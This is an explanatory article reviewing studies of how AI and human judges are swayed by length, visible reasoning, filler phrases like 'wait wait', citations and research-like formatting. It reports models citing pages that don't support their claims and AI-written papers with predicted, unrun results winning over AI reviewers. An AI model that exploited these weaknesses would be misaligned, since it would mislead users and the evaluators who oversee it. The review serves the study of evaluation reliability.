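GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%, but it was that high only because the easier pairs are twice as common. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. For GPT-4o, that is roughly the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of pair, 85.3% and 26.3%. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original benchmark and 50% on the balanced one. The original score is therefore poor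 evidence that GPT-4o was using the image, and removing the image lowered its accuracy by only one point.

The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. The labels record human preferences, and people may sometimes choose a less informative answer because it is clearer, not because it is correct. The researchers also found many labelling errors and corrected them by hand, but any they missed would affect the smaller group of pairs more and so exaggerate the gap. The judges they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are also no longer the strongest available.

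More informative answers are usually longer, so Zou and colleagues tested whether length explained the bias. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by at most about five words. The informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the bias therefore came from how informative the answers appeared, and would remain in a judge that ignored length.

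Long reports give a judge even more material that looks informative. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe a chemistry question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The model Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while human experts gave it 5.87. As outputs grew longer, judges' accuracy generally fell on three of the six data sets but showed no steady decline on the other three. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the judges preferred longer outputs.

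Asking the judge for separate marks for correctness and style may not solve the problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four language-model judges mark answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the marks had a rank correlation above 0.93. Some of the overlap may be genuine, since a stronger model can be better in every respect, but a correctness mark that closely follows the style mark gives a developer little help in telling the two apart.

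### When length is deserved

Soumik's judges were right to choose complete answers over cut-off ones. Extra length is justified when it answers part of the question or helps the reader check the answer. The right length depends on the question, which is consistent with the finding that length influences judges less on factual lookups.

A good judge may therefore have a positive length coefficient on ordinary answers, but when two answers differ only in padding, it should either have no preference or prefer the shorter one. Human judges come close to this pattern. Their length coefficient is positive in the public votes, and they clearly preferred the shorter version in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

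Removing a reward model's preference for length can improve it or leave it nearly useless, depending on what else it can learn from the data. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced their preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the new reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.09). A policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and beat that policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, apparently because there was little to learn from those ratings apart from length.

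Some language-model judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's tests, show little preference for length. In the study by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with people 32.9 points more often when the answer they preferred was the longer one, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference was only 9.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had an informativeness bias of 40.6 points, so a judge can show little length bias and still reward details that it hasn't checked.

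## Visible reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have to decide whether a judge should see it. Reasoning gives the judge more to check. A judge that doesn't know when Toyota came to the United States will struggle to check the answer "1958", but it may spot a mistake in the steps that led to it. But reasoning is also full of the specific, plausible detail that judges tend to reward without checking.

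Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how visible reasoning affects judges' decisions. They had models answer factual questions and maths problems, then showed ten judges the same answers twice, once alone and once with the reasoning. The prompt told the judge to reply only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct or "uncertain" otherwise, so the judges couldn't reason before deciding. The researchers counted "certain" as accepting the answer.

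In the main test, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 500 short factual questions from a data set called Natural Questions and got 23.2% of them right. Two of the judges, Qwen3-8B itself and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, reacted in opposite ways:

| Judge | Sees reasoning | Pass rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
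| Qwen3-8B | No | 57.8% | 50% | 84% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 88.0% | 86% | 96% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 43.0% | 29% | 91% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 18.8% | 8% | 56% | 84.0% |

Tu and colleagues call a judge's acceptance of wrong answers "overconfidence" and report it as a share of all answers, right and wrong. For the Qwen3-8B judge, this share was 38.2% without the reasoning and 65.8% with it. Since 76.8% of all answers were wrong, the judge accepted about 50% of the wrong answers (38.2/76.8) when it didn't see the reasoning and about 86% (65.8/76.8) when it did.

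All seven of the weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. One of them, GLM4-Z1-32B, had the lowest false-positive rate of all ten judges without the reasoning (19%), but its rate rose to 57% with it. One question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. The reasoning started with the wrong album for the song, then gave the girl's name as Amanda Kessel, described as a fan who was in the video, and included a check that only repeated the claim. The right answer was Lisa Stelly. Each step was consistent with the one before it, so a judge that didn't know the answer had no obvious reason to object.

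Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter, rejecting 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its agreement with the truth still rose, largely because most of the answers were wrong, which favours a strict judge. If half the answers had been right and it had accepted right and wrong ones at the rates observed, its agreement would have fallen from 81% to 74%. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3.1 would have improved slightly (73% to 76%) and GPT-4o would have got slightly worse (79% to 77%). The strong judges used the reasoning to catch mistakes, but they also began rejecting many right answers.

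Some of those rejections may have been reasonable given the prompt. Tu and colleagues point out that a model can reach a right answer by flawed or hesitant reasoning. A judge that notices the flaws may then no longer be "certain". Reasoning can also contain useful clues. In the Toyota example, the model answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources give 1957, the reference answer.

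When most answers are right, a judge's agreement can also rise while it gets worse at catching wrong ones. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of school maths problems correctly, and showing its reasoning to a Qwen3-8B judge raised the judge's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%. But the judge had begun to accept nearly every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning.

### When strong judges are misled

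Claude's resistance depended on which model wrote the reasoning. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with answers from stronger models. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, first without the reasoning and then with it, again calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B | Answers by Qwen3-32B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% to 86% | 57% to 91% | 23% to 91% |
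| GPT-4o | 30% to 29% | 32% to 38% | 17% to 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% to 23% | 48% to 39% | 18% to 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% to 8% | 2% to 2% | 12% to 63% |

All four judges doubted most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when they couldn't see its reasoning, but accepted most of them when they could. A lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, because the judges had correctly doubted many of the same answers before seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it is wrong, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, a judge that copes well with a weak model's reasoning may fail on a better model's.

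The size of the effect also varies between experiments. In one on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 36.6% of the questions correctly. When Qwen3-8B also judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its false-positive rate only from 42% to 49%. Seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's false-positive rate on the same answers from 68% to 52%. The jump from 50% to 86% is therefore not typical of small judges.

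Visible reasoning can also mislead people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that participants who could not check an AI's answers accepted more of them when they saw its reasoning, whether or not the answers were right.

### What makes reasoning persuasive

A judge's score might depend on whether a model shows any reasoning at all, or on the content of that reasoning. Tu and colleagues tested this by inserting into Qwen3-8B's reasoning a short passage of true but irrelevant general knowledge, such as the length of the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water. In other versions they made some of these facts false, for instance by giving the Earth a 100-day orbit. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right.

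When the true facts came at the start of the reasoning, the Qwen3-8B judge's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, slightly below its 63.0% with no reasoning. GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it rejected almost every right answer. Only Llama3-8B's stayed nearly the same, going from 97.2% to 92.8%. The same facts lowered pass rates less when they came at the end of the reasoning, where the Qwen3-8B judge still accepted 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%.

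Making the facts false usually lowered pass rates further, but increasing the number of false statements did not reliably increase the effect. GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of answers when three statements were false and 23.4% when all the altered statements were false.

Tu and colleagues say that inserting true facts tests fluency, but it may test relevance more, because a paragraph about boiling water in the middle of a question about pop music could make a judge suspect that the model had malfunctioned. Either way, judges don't reward reasoning just for being there, and they think less of an answer when its reasoning is visibly odd, even if the oddity doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

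Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, came to a similar conclusion with newer models. They gave 14 judges a picture, a question and a fixed answer, and changed only the explanation. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 28.6% when they saw the reasoning the model had written with its answer, and 29.7% when they saw a plain justification written afterwards.

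Deliberately persuasive arguments did no better than the plain justification. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense information, and the judges still rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers on average. How rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how well it worked.

Empty text shaped like an explanation had the opposite effect, making the judges slightly less willing to accept answers. Reasoning borrowed from another question made them much less willing, raising their rejection rate for correct answers by 30.7 percentage points. The judges were evidently responding to support for the particular answer, and generic signs of explanation weren't enough.

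This support made the judges more willing to accept right answers too. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to say yes. It uses two quantities:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

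The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.5. When they saw the model's reasoning, they rejected only 28.6% of wrong answers and 11.7% of right ones. d′ changed little, to about 0.6, but c fell to −0.9.

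Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they made this calculation for each judge separately. On average, c fell by 0.45, while d′ showed no clear change. Reasoning therefore worked much like a constant bonus, which matters when the judge must accept or reject each answer, or when only some answers come with reasoning. The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

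Knowing the answer protected the judges only partly. On a set of easy questions, they gave the right answer themselves 93.2% of the time, yet persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. (Some evaluation designs make the judge solve the problem before it sees the answer, which is a stronger precaution than merely using a judge that could solve it.)

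Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. On a second data set, however, explanations misled Luna, as they did most of the other judges.

### Phrases that imitate thinking

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me think", and training can make such phrases habitual. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested whether these phrases alone sway judges. In the first version, from July 2025, they called the effect "reasoning theater" bias.

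The researchers asked 17 models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5, to choose between a right and a wrong option. Ten were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and seven were standard models. They placed "wait wait", "Let me think." or "However, on the second thought." between the two options. They used eight sets of 100 questions each. Four sets came from data on which of two answers people prefer, and four were exam questions cut down to two options. The table shows average accuracy on three of the sets. Truthy-DPO, one of the preference sets, contains pairs of answers that differ in factual accuracy.

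| Question set and judges | No phrase | "wait wait" | "Let me think" | "On the second thought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy-DPO, standard | 65% | 57% | 56% | 54% |
| Truthy-DPO, reasoning | 63% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| Chemistry, standard | 78% | 71% | 76% | 67% |
| Chemistry, reasoning | 76% | 72% | 75% | 70% |
| Psychology, standard | 92% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Psychology, reasoning | 90% | 87% | 88% | 89% |

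The phrases lowered the judges' accuracy most on questions they already found hard. Accuracy fell by no more than three points on psychology questions, which the judges nearly always got right.

The judges may not have taken the phrases as signs of thought. The wrong option always came second, straight after the phrase. "However, on the second thought" normally introduces a correction, so a judge could reasonably read it as withdrawing the first option. Settling this would require putting the right option second and checking whether the same phrases raised accuracy.

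Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable than standard ones, but their accuracy figures don't support this. Standard models lost at least as much accuracy on the two worst-affected sets in the table. The conclusion is based mainly on how often a judge kept its original choice after the phrase appeared. On Truthy-DPO, standard models did so 65% of the time and reasoning models 55%. But the researchers used a setting that makes the models' answers vary from one run to the next, so some choices would have changed without any phrase, and reasoning models may have been less consistent to begin with.

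Small differences in this study are unreliable, since two of its tables give different average accuracies, 57% and 67%, for reasoning models facing "wait wait" on Truthy-DPO.

Wang and colleagues also added fake arguments for the wrong option, this time with the options in random order. On Truthy-DPO, a single sentence such as "Most experts agree B is correct" lowered accuracy to 49% for standard models and 44% for reasoning models. A longer argument in several steps lowered it only to 60% for both. An argument written to look like a change of mind after reconsideration had an effect between the two. On chemistry questions, all three kinds of argument lowered standard models' accuracy to around 40%, worse than guessing, while reasoning models stayed between 55% and 59%. A bare claim could lower accuracy as much as a show of careful thought, or more. Similarly, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found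 that false claims of progress swayed judges of web agents more than a careful-sounding style did.

The researchers tried to fix this by telling the judge, in the prompt, either to look for sound logic and ignore presentation or to reflect on whether superficial features were influencing it. On chemistry questions with "wait wait", the reflection prompt raised reasoning models' average accuracy from 77% to 87%, and eight of the ten models improved. But these models scored only 76% with no phrase and no special prompt, so the reflection prompt may have helped them with chemistry in general without making them ignore the phrase.

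The paper also warns that reflection can backfire, because the phrase "on the second thought" lowered reasoning models' accuracy on Truthy-DPO by 8 points. That drop comes entirely from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The average for the other nine models changed by less than a point.

Findings from other research differ on whether judges that reason are harder to sway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges which reasoned first were better at ignoring features such as length and order. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested reasoning models from four families, and matching models that don't reason, for biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. No reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The two studies could both be right because they looked at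 different biases, and reasoning may help a judge disregard length but not a misleading suggestion.

### Which steps changed the answer

Some developers have judges score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. This assumes that a judge can tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by measuring what each step did.

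They cut a model's reasoning off after each step in turn, had the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If the model reaches that answer 52% of the time when cut off just before a step and 94% when cut off just after it, the step raised the chance by 42 percentage points. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points in either direction.

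In one real geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of a correct answer from 52% to 94%. The two sentences look like the same kind of self-checking, so a judge that gives credit for self-checking would reward both.

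Only about 2% of the steps in maths solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B were consequential. Du and colleagues asked four judge models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate how much each step had mattered. They scored each judge on how well its ratings placed consequential steps above the rest. Because the measurements of which steps were consequential contain error, even a perfect judge could not get full marks, so the researchers estimated the highest possible score. The best judge scored between a ninth and a sixth of that estimate.

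Training helped models identify important steps, but mostly in wrong solutions. The researchers trained models on the measured effects of steps, then had them pick out the 0.5% of steps they rated most important. In wrong solutions to problems like those in training, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, close to the best possible. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were. This may be partly because wrong solutions often fail at the very end, when the model gives an answer its working doesn't support, and that step is easy to find. The consequential steps in correct solutions are harder to recognise, although they are probably the ones a developer would most want to reward.

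The other 98% of steps may still contribute to the answer and not just be for show. A step can be essential and still leave the chance of a correct answer unchanged if the model was always going to write it. When Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode was turned on, the share of solutions that were likely to end up right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. The chance at the first step already takes account of the reasoning still to come, so reasoning can improve the results without producing a visible turning point.

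Another experiment comes closer to identifying reasoning that did not affect the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas in which most people thought the dilemma's author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, the model followed the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

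## Citations, figures and the look of research

Unlike most reasoning steps, a citation lets readers check a claim without redoing the work, but only if they open the source. To a judge who doesn't, a bracketed number or link looks the same whether or not the source supports the claim. Chatbots now attach links to everyday answers, and other AI systems produce long research reports and whole scientific papers with charts and references.

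Search Arena voters preferred longer answers, and they also preferred answers with more citations. Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. When they added the number of cited sources to their regression, its coefficient was 0.209. This means that if two chatbots were equally strong, an answer one unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time.

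They then tested whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each claim and labelled the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.273. Either figure gives a 57% chance of winning, so voters seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

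Contradicting citations had no significant effect in either direction, but 800 conversations may contain too few of them to reveal a moderate effect. When the researchers read examples of citations labeled "irrelevant", they found invented connections and loosely related sources, but also inferences that departed only slightly from the page. Even a voter who opened the link could miss those slight departures.

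Like the results on length, these are only correlations. A chatbot that searches more widely may write a better answer and also cite more pages. The search model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more material and 57.6% when set to retrieve less. Longer answers also have room for more citations of every kind, and the paper's main text doesn't state whether the citation regression adjusted for length.

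Some results don't fit a simple preference for more citations. Reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet the three most successful chatbots were all reasoning models. Among answers with the same number of citations, those citing Wikipedia did slightly worse, and those citing technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad or too old for the question, so voters may have paid some attention to what the sources were.

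### Citations added after the answer

An experiment can separate citations from the research that normally produces them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five.

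GPT-4 wrote the answer first, and the website then searched for the answer's text to find these citations. They could not have made the answer more correct, so they only gave the appearance of effort. Some participants saw links that matched the answer, while others saw random links taken from other people's questions.

People trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, but random links raised trust less than matching ones. Five citations didn't raise trust more than one. Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. The addresses may have put them off, or they may have checked answers they already doubted.

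The experiment has two weaknesses. Answers with citations took slightly longer to arrive, and Tan and colleagues found that people can rate an answer as more thoughtful after a longer wait. The analysis of citation numbers also treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Because it used random assignment, the experiment is still stronger evidence that a citation can raise trust by itself than the Search Arena votes are. It does not support the idea that each extra citation raises trust further.

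Citations can affect language models too. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. The models hallucinated more often when a claim came with a citation, real or invented. The prestige of the cited journal or conference made almost no difference. The experiment measured what the models said, not how they scored other models' answers.

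### Experts who prefer fewer citations

Researchers judging answers to scientific questions had a different preference from Search Arena's voters. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between AI answers with citations. The team then had four openly downloadable language models judge the same pairs.

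They measured the number of citations and the variety of sources separately. For variety they used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. For an answer with eight citations, the entropy is 0 if they all go to one source, 2 if they are split evenly among four sources, and 3 if each goes to a different source.

The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when its lead on each measure grew by one standard deviation. The regression also adjusted for answer length and for how much content each answer had that the other lacked.

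| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | +5.2 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | No clear effect |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

The experts preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. All four models favoured variety more strongly than the experts did, but their preferences on the number of citations differed. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, penalised extra citations far more than the experts did.

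The experts' preferences were similar in a second data set, ResearchQA, though it has only 169 usable comparisons. An answer gained 11.7 points for more varied sources, lost 6.5 for more citations, and lost 10.1 when the citation numbers in its text didn't match its reference list. None of the models penalized extra citations or mismatched references as strongly as the experts did on this data set.

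Part of the conflict with Search Arena comes from what the researchers counted. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, and an answer with more sources usually has more variety as well. Hou and colleagues held variety fixed when they measured the effect of more citations, so the extra citations often go to sources the answer has already cited. Experts may dislike that repetition without disliking a long reference list. If an answer were one standard deviation ahead on both number of citations and variety, adding the two effects would put it about 2 points behind on SciArena but 5 points ahead on ResearchQA. This rough sum suggests that experts have no consistent objection to answers that draw on more sources.

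The two sites also differ in whether more citations can mean a better search. They can on Search Arena, where each chatbot did its own searching. SciArena gave both models the same retrieved documents, so the one that cited more had not found more. The SciArena analysis also adjusts for length and content, which removes credit that citations might otherwise get for accompanying a fuller answer.

Expertise could also matter. In one SciArena pair, an answer cites four references for the general claim that larger models tend to handle many languages better. A researcher may see the references as padding, while a casual reader may think the claim is well supported. The experts could also open the sources, unlike the language-model judges, but Ding and colleagues' participants rarely looked even at the addresses. Noticing that a reference list doesn't match the text takes only careful reading.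 No study has varied expertise, access and type of question separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

Hou and colleagues also ran a matched-pair test on the language-model judges. They altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the reference titles or giving wrong publication years lowered all four judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses among the references, so that they no longer matched the titles, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two judges.

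Every judge penalised incorrect past years in the references more than future ones, although a publication date in the future is plainly impossible. This may be because a random past year makes a source look out of date, while a future year makes it look new.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Trusting AI citations without checking them would do little harm if they were nearly always accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. Software matched each claim with its citation and tried to open the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the model's judgments by hand to calibrate the check for factual support.

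Results for six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the cited page supported between 39% and 77% of cited claims, depending on the model. A judge who clicked a link and glanced at the page would miss many of the unsupported claims. Of every 100 cited claims by GPT-5 Mini, about 87 linked to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported only 39, so at least 48 unsupported claims would pass a quick look. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives at least 19.

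Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but a claim can be true even if the page cited for it doesn't say so. The check also counted a claim as a failure if its support was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own, though the writer may have meant it to cover only the last one. These choices probably make the citations look worse than they are. Correcting for them would bring the lowest figures close to 100% only if they had caused a great many of the failures.

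Citations became less reliable when the models could search more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 per report, the share of claims with support fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the drop came between the limits of 2 and 10 calls. At every limit, the links worked and the pages were relevant in at least 92% of cases.

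The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. A report based on more searches may make many more claims, so it may contain just as many supported claims even if their share is lower. But a citation picked at random from that report is more likely not to support its claim, even though the report shows more signs of work.

### Judging whole research reports

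A judge of a long report has to weigh hundreds of claims along with the structure, sources and depth of analysis. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 automated judges on 331 sets of two to four reports. To decide which report in each set was best, language models scored each one against a detailed rubric, and people who had or were studying for PhDs then checked the rankings. These annotators agreed only 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, so the rankings are far from perfect.

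The better general-purpose language models chose the preferred report in 75% to 92% of pairs, while trained reward models reached 68% at most. Removing web addresses from the reports hardly changed either group's accuracy, which suggests that the judges weren't relying much on the links. They could still favor well-referenced reports. References can remain visible without their addresses, and a preference that helps on some pairs and hurts on others may leave average accuracy unchanged.

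Liu and colleagues then classified 52 wrong judgments by hand, from cases where at least two of three language-model judges had made the same mistake:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Judged on qualities that the rubric did not ask for | 63.5% |
| Lacked or misread a relevant fact | 7.7% |
| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% |
| Took structure or length for quality | 7.7% |
| Other, such as giving no reasons | 13.5% |

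Structure and length account for only 4 of the 52 errors. When a language model later classified all the judges' errors, they made up 5.5%. But Liu and colleagues built the benchmark to limit this kind of mistake, keeping only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other after links were removed. The rate could be higher for an ordinary collection of reports.

Their example of a structural error doesn't seem to fit that limit. In it, two reports answer a question about Streamable HTTP, a way for AI tools to exchange data over the web. The better report was short and cited the official specification. The other was about four times as long, with diagrams, code, many headings, and performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 chose the longer one and gave its diagrams, code and clear headings as reasons.

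In the study of long outputs by Chen, Dong and colleagues, the judge Qwen3-Max made a mistake on the same topic. A 14,000-token report mainly described the wrong method of streaming data, one with a similar purpose to the right one. Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and scored the report 8.85, while human experts gave it 5.37. The judge did not know the subject, and the long, orderly report gave it no reason to suspect a mistake.

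Effort signals also appear in the other error categories. One report on lifelong learning in neural networks had no references, but named a journal and gave a power saving of "60.82%". Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it over a report with 40 real references and praised it for being specific, while also flagging that its citations might not be real. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure to notice bad sourcing, although the judge had flagged the problem. The exact figure seems to have influenced the choice more than the doubtful citations did.

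Some cases in the largest category may also involve effort signals. On a question about training small models, the judges preferred a report with concrete test results and 32 different references, some of them recent. The other report had 21 references, which repeated the same few sources, but it covered more of the points in the rubric. Whether the judges were wrong depends on how much one trusts the rubric. A reader who wanted recent experimental evidence might have agreed with them.

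The 7.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the look of research misleads a judge. It covers one narrow category in a small sample of difficult cases. It is also a share of errors, not of all judgments, and doesn't measure how much structure changes a score.

*Super Research* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether judges respond to content. The researchers removed one to three key facts from each of 120 reports, or added one to three relevant facts. The rest of each report stayed the same, so its appearance hardly changed. The language-model judge's scores moved in the right direction in only 14.8% to 22.2% of cases. The benchmark's own graph-based measure did so in 57.4% to 79.6%.

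Those low rates count an unchanged score as a failure, so they don't show that the judge usually preferred the worse version. Judges often give long reports the same few marks. When Liu and colleagues had judges score one report at a time, the most common scores were 80 and 85 out of 100. Even if a judge notices a few missing facts, the score may not change.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

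Scientific papers follow strict conventions, so a paper can look like research without containing any. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 papers people submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. The AI system searched the literature, chose an idea and planned experiments, but predicted the results instead of running them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers did not let it predict a larger improvement than the matching human paper reported.

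Three AI reviewers then scored both sets. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for human papers and the second for AI papers. The win rates leave out ties.

| AI reviewer | Average score out of 10 | Head-to-head wins | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 and 5.77 | 19% and 47% | 47% and 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 and 5.86 | 19% and 42% | 49% and 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 and 5.79 | 29% and 43% | 47% and 71% |

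All three reviewers scored the AI papers higher. The gaps in average score were small, but they changed a lot of decisions because many papers were close to the acceptance mark of 6. These reviewers were not generally incompetent. On a separate set of human papers, half of which the conference had accepted, GPT-5.5 predicted the decision correctly 80% of the time.

People who judged some of the same papers chose the human-written ones more often. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. Two annotators judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%.

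This is weaker evidence of general disagreement than it appears. Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most, so these are the pairs where the reviewers were most likely to have overrated it. The percentages also come from only 30 judgments, of which 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and 3 were ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The result shows that people did not share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences, but it does not show that people prefer human papers overall.

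A preference for length can't explain the AI reviewers' scores, because the AI papers were shorter than the human ones. Style may explain part of the gap. When a language model rewrote 40% of the text of human papers but kept their content, including the reported results, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This is similar to a matched-pair comparison, but clearer writing is a real merit in a paper, and rewriting can change more than style.

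The reviewers also scored papers about the failures and risks of AI models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. Li and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes models favour positive text. Arena found a similar preference in public votes, where cheerful answers beat neutral ones, so part of the AI papers' advantage may come from an upbeat tone rather than an appearance of thorough research.

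In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers accepted up to 82.0% of AI-written papers that contained no real experiments. The reviewers saw only the finished papers, so they had no way of knowing that nobody had run the experiments.

### Figures and charts

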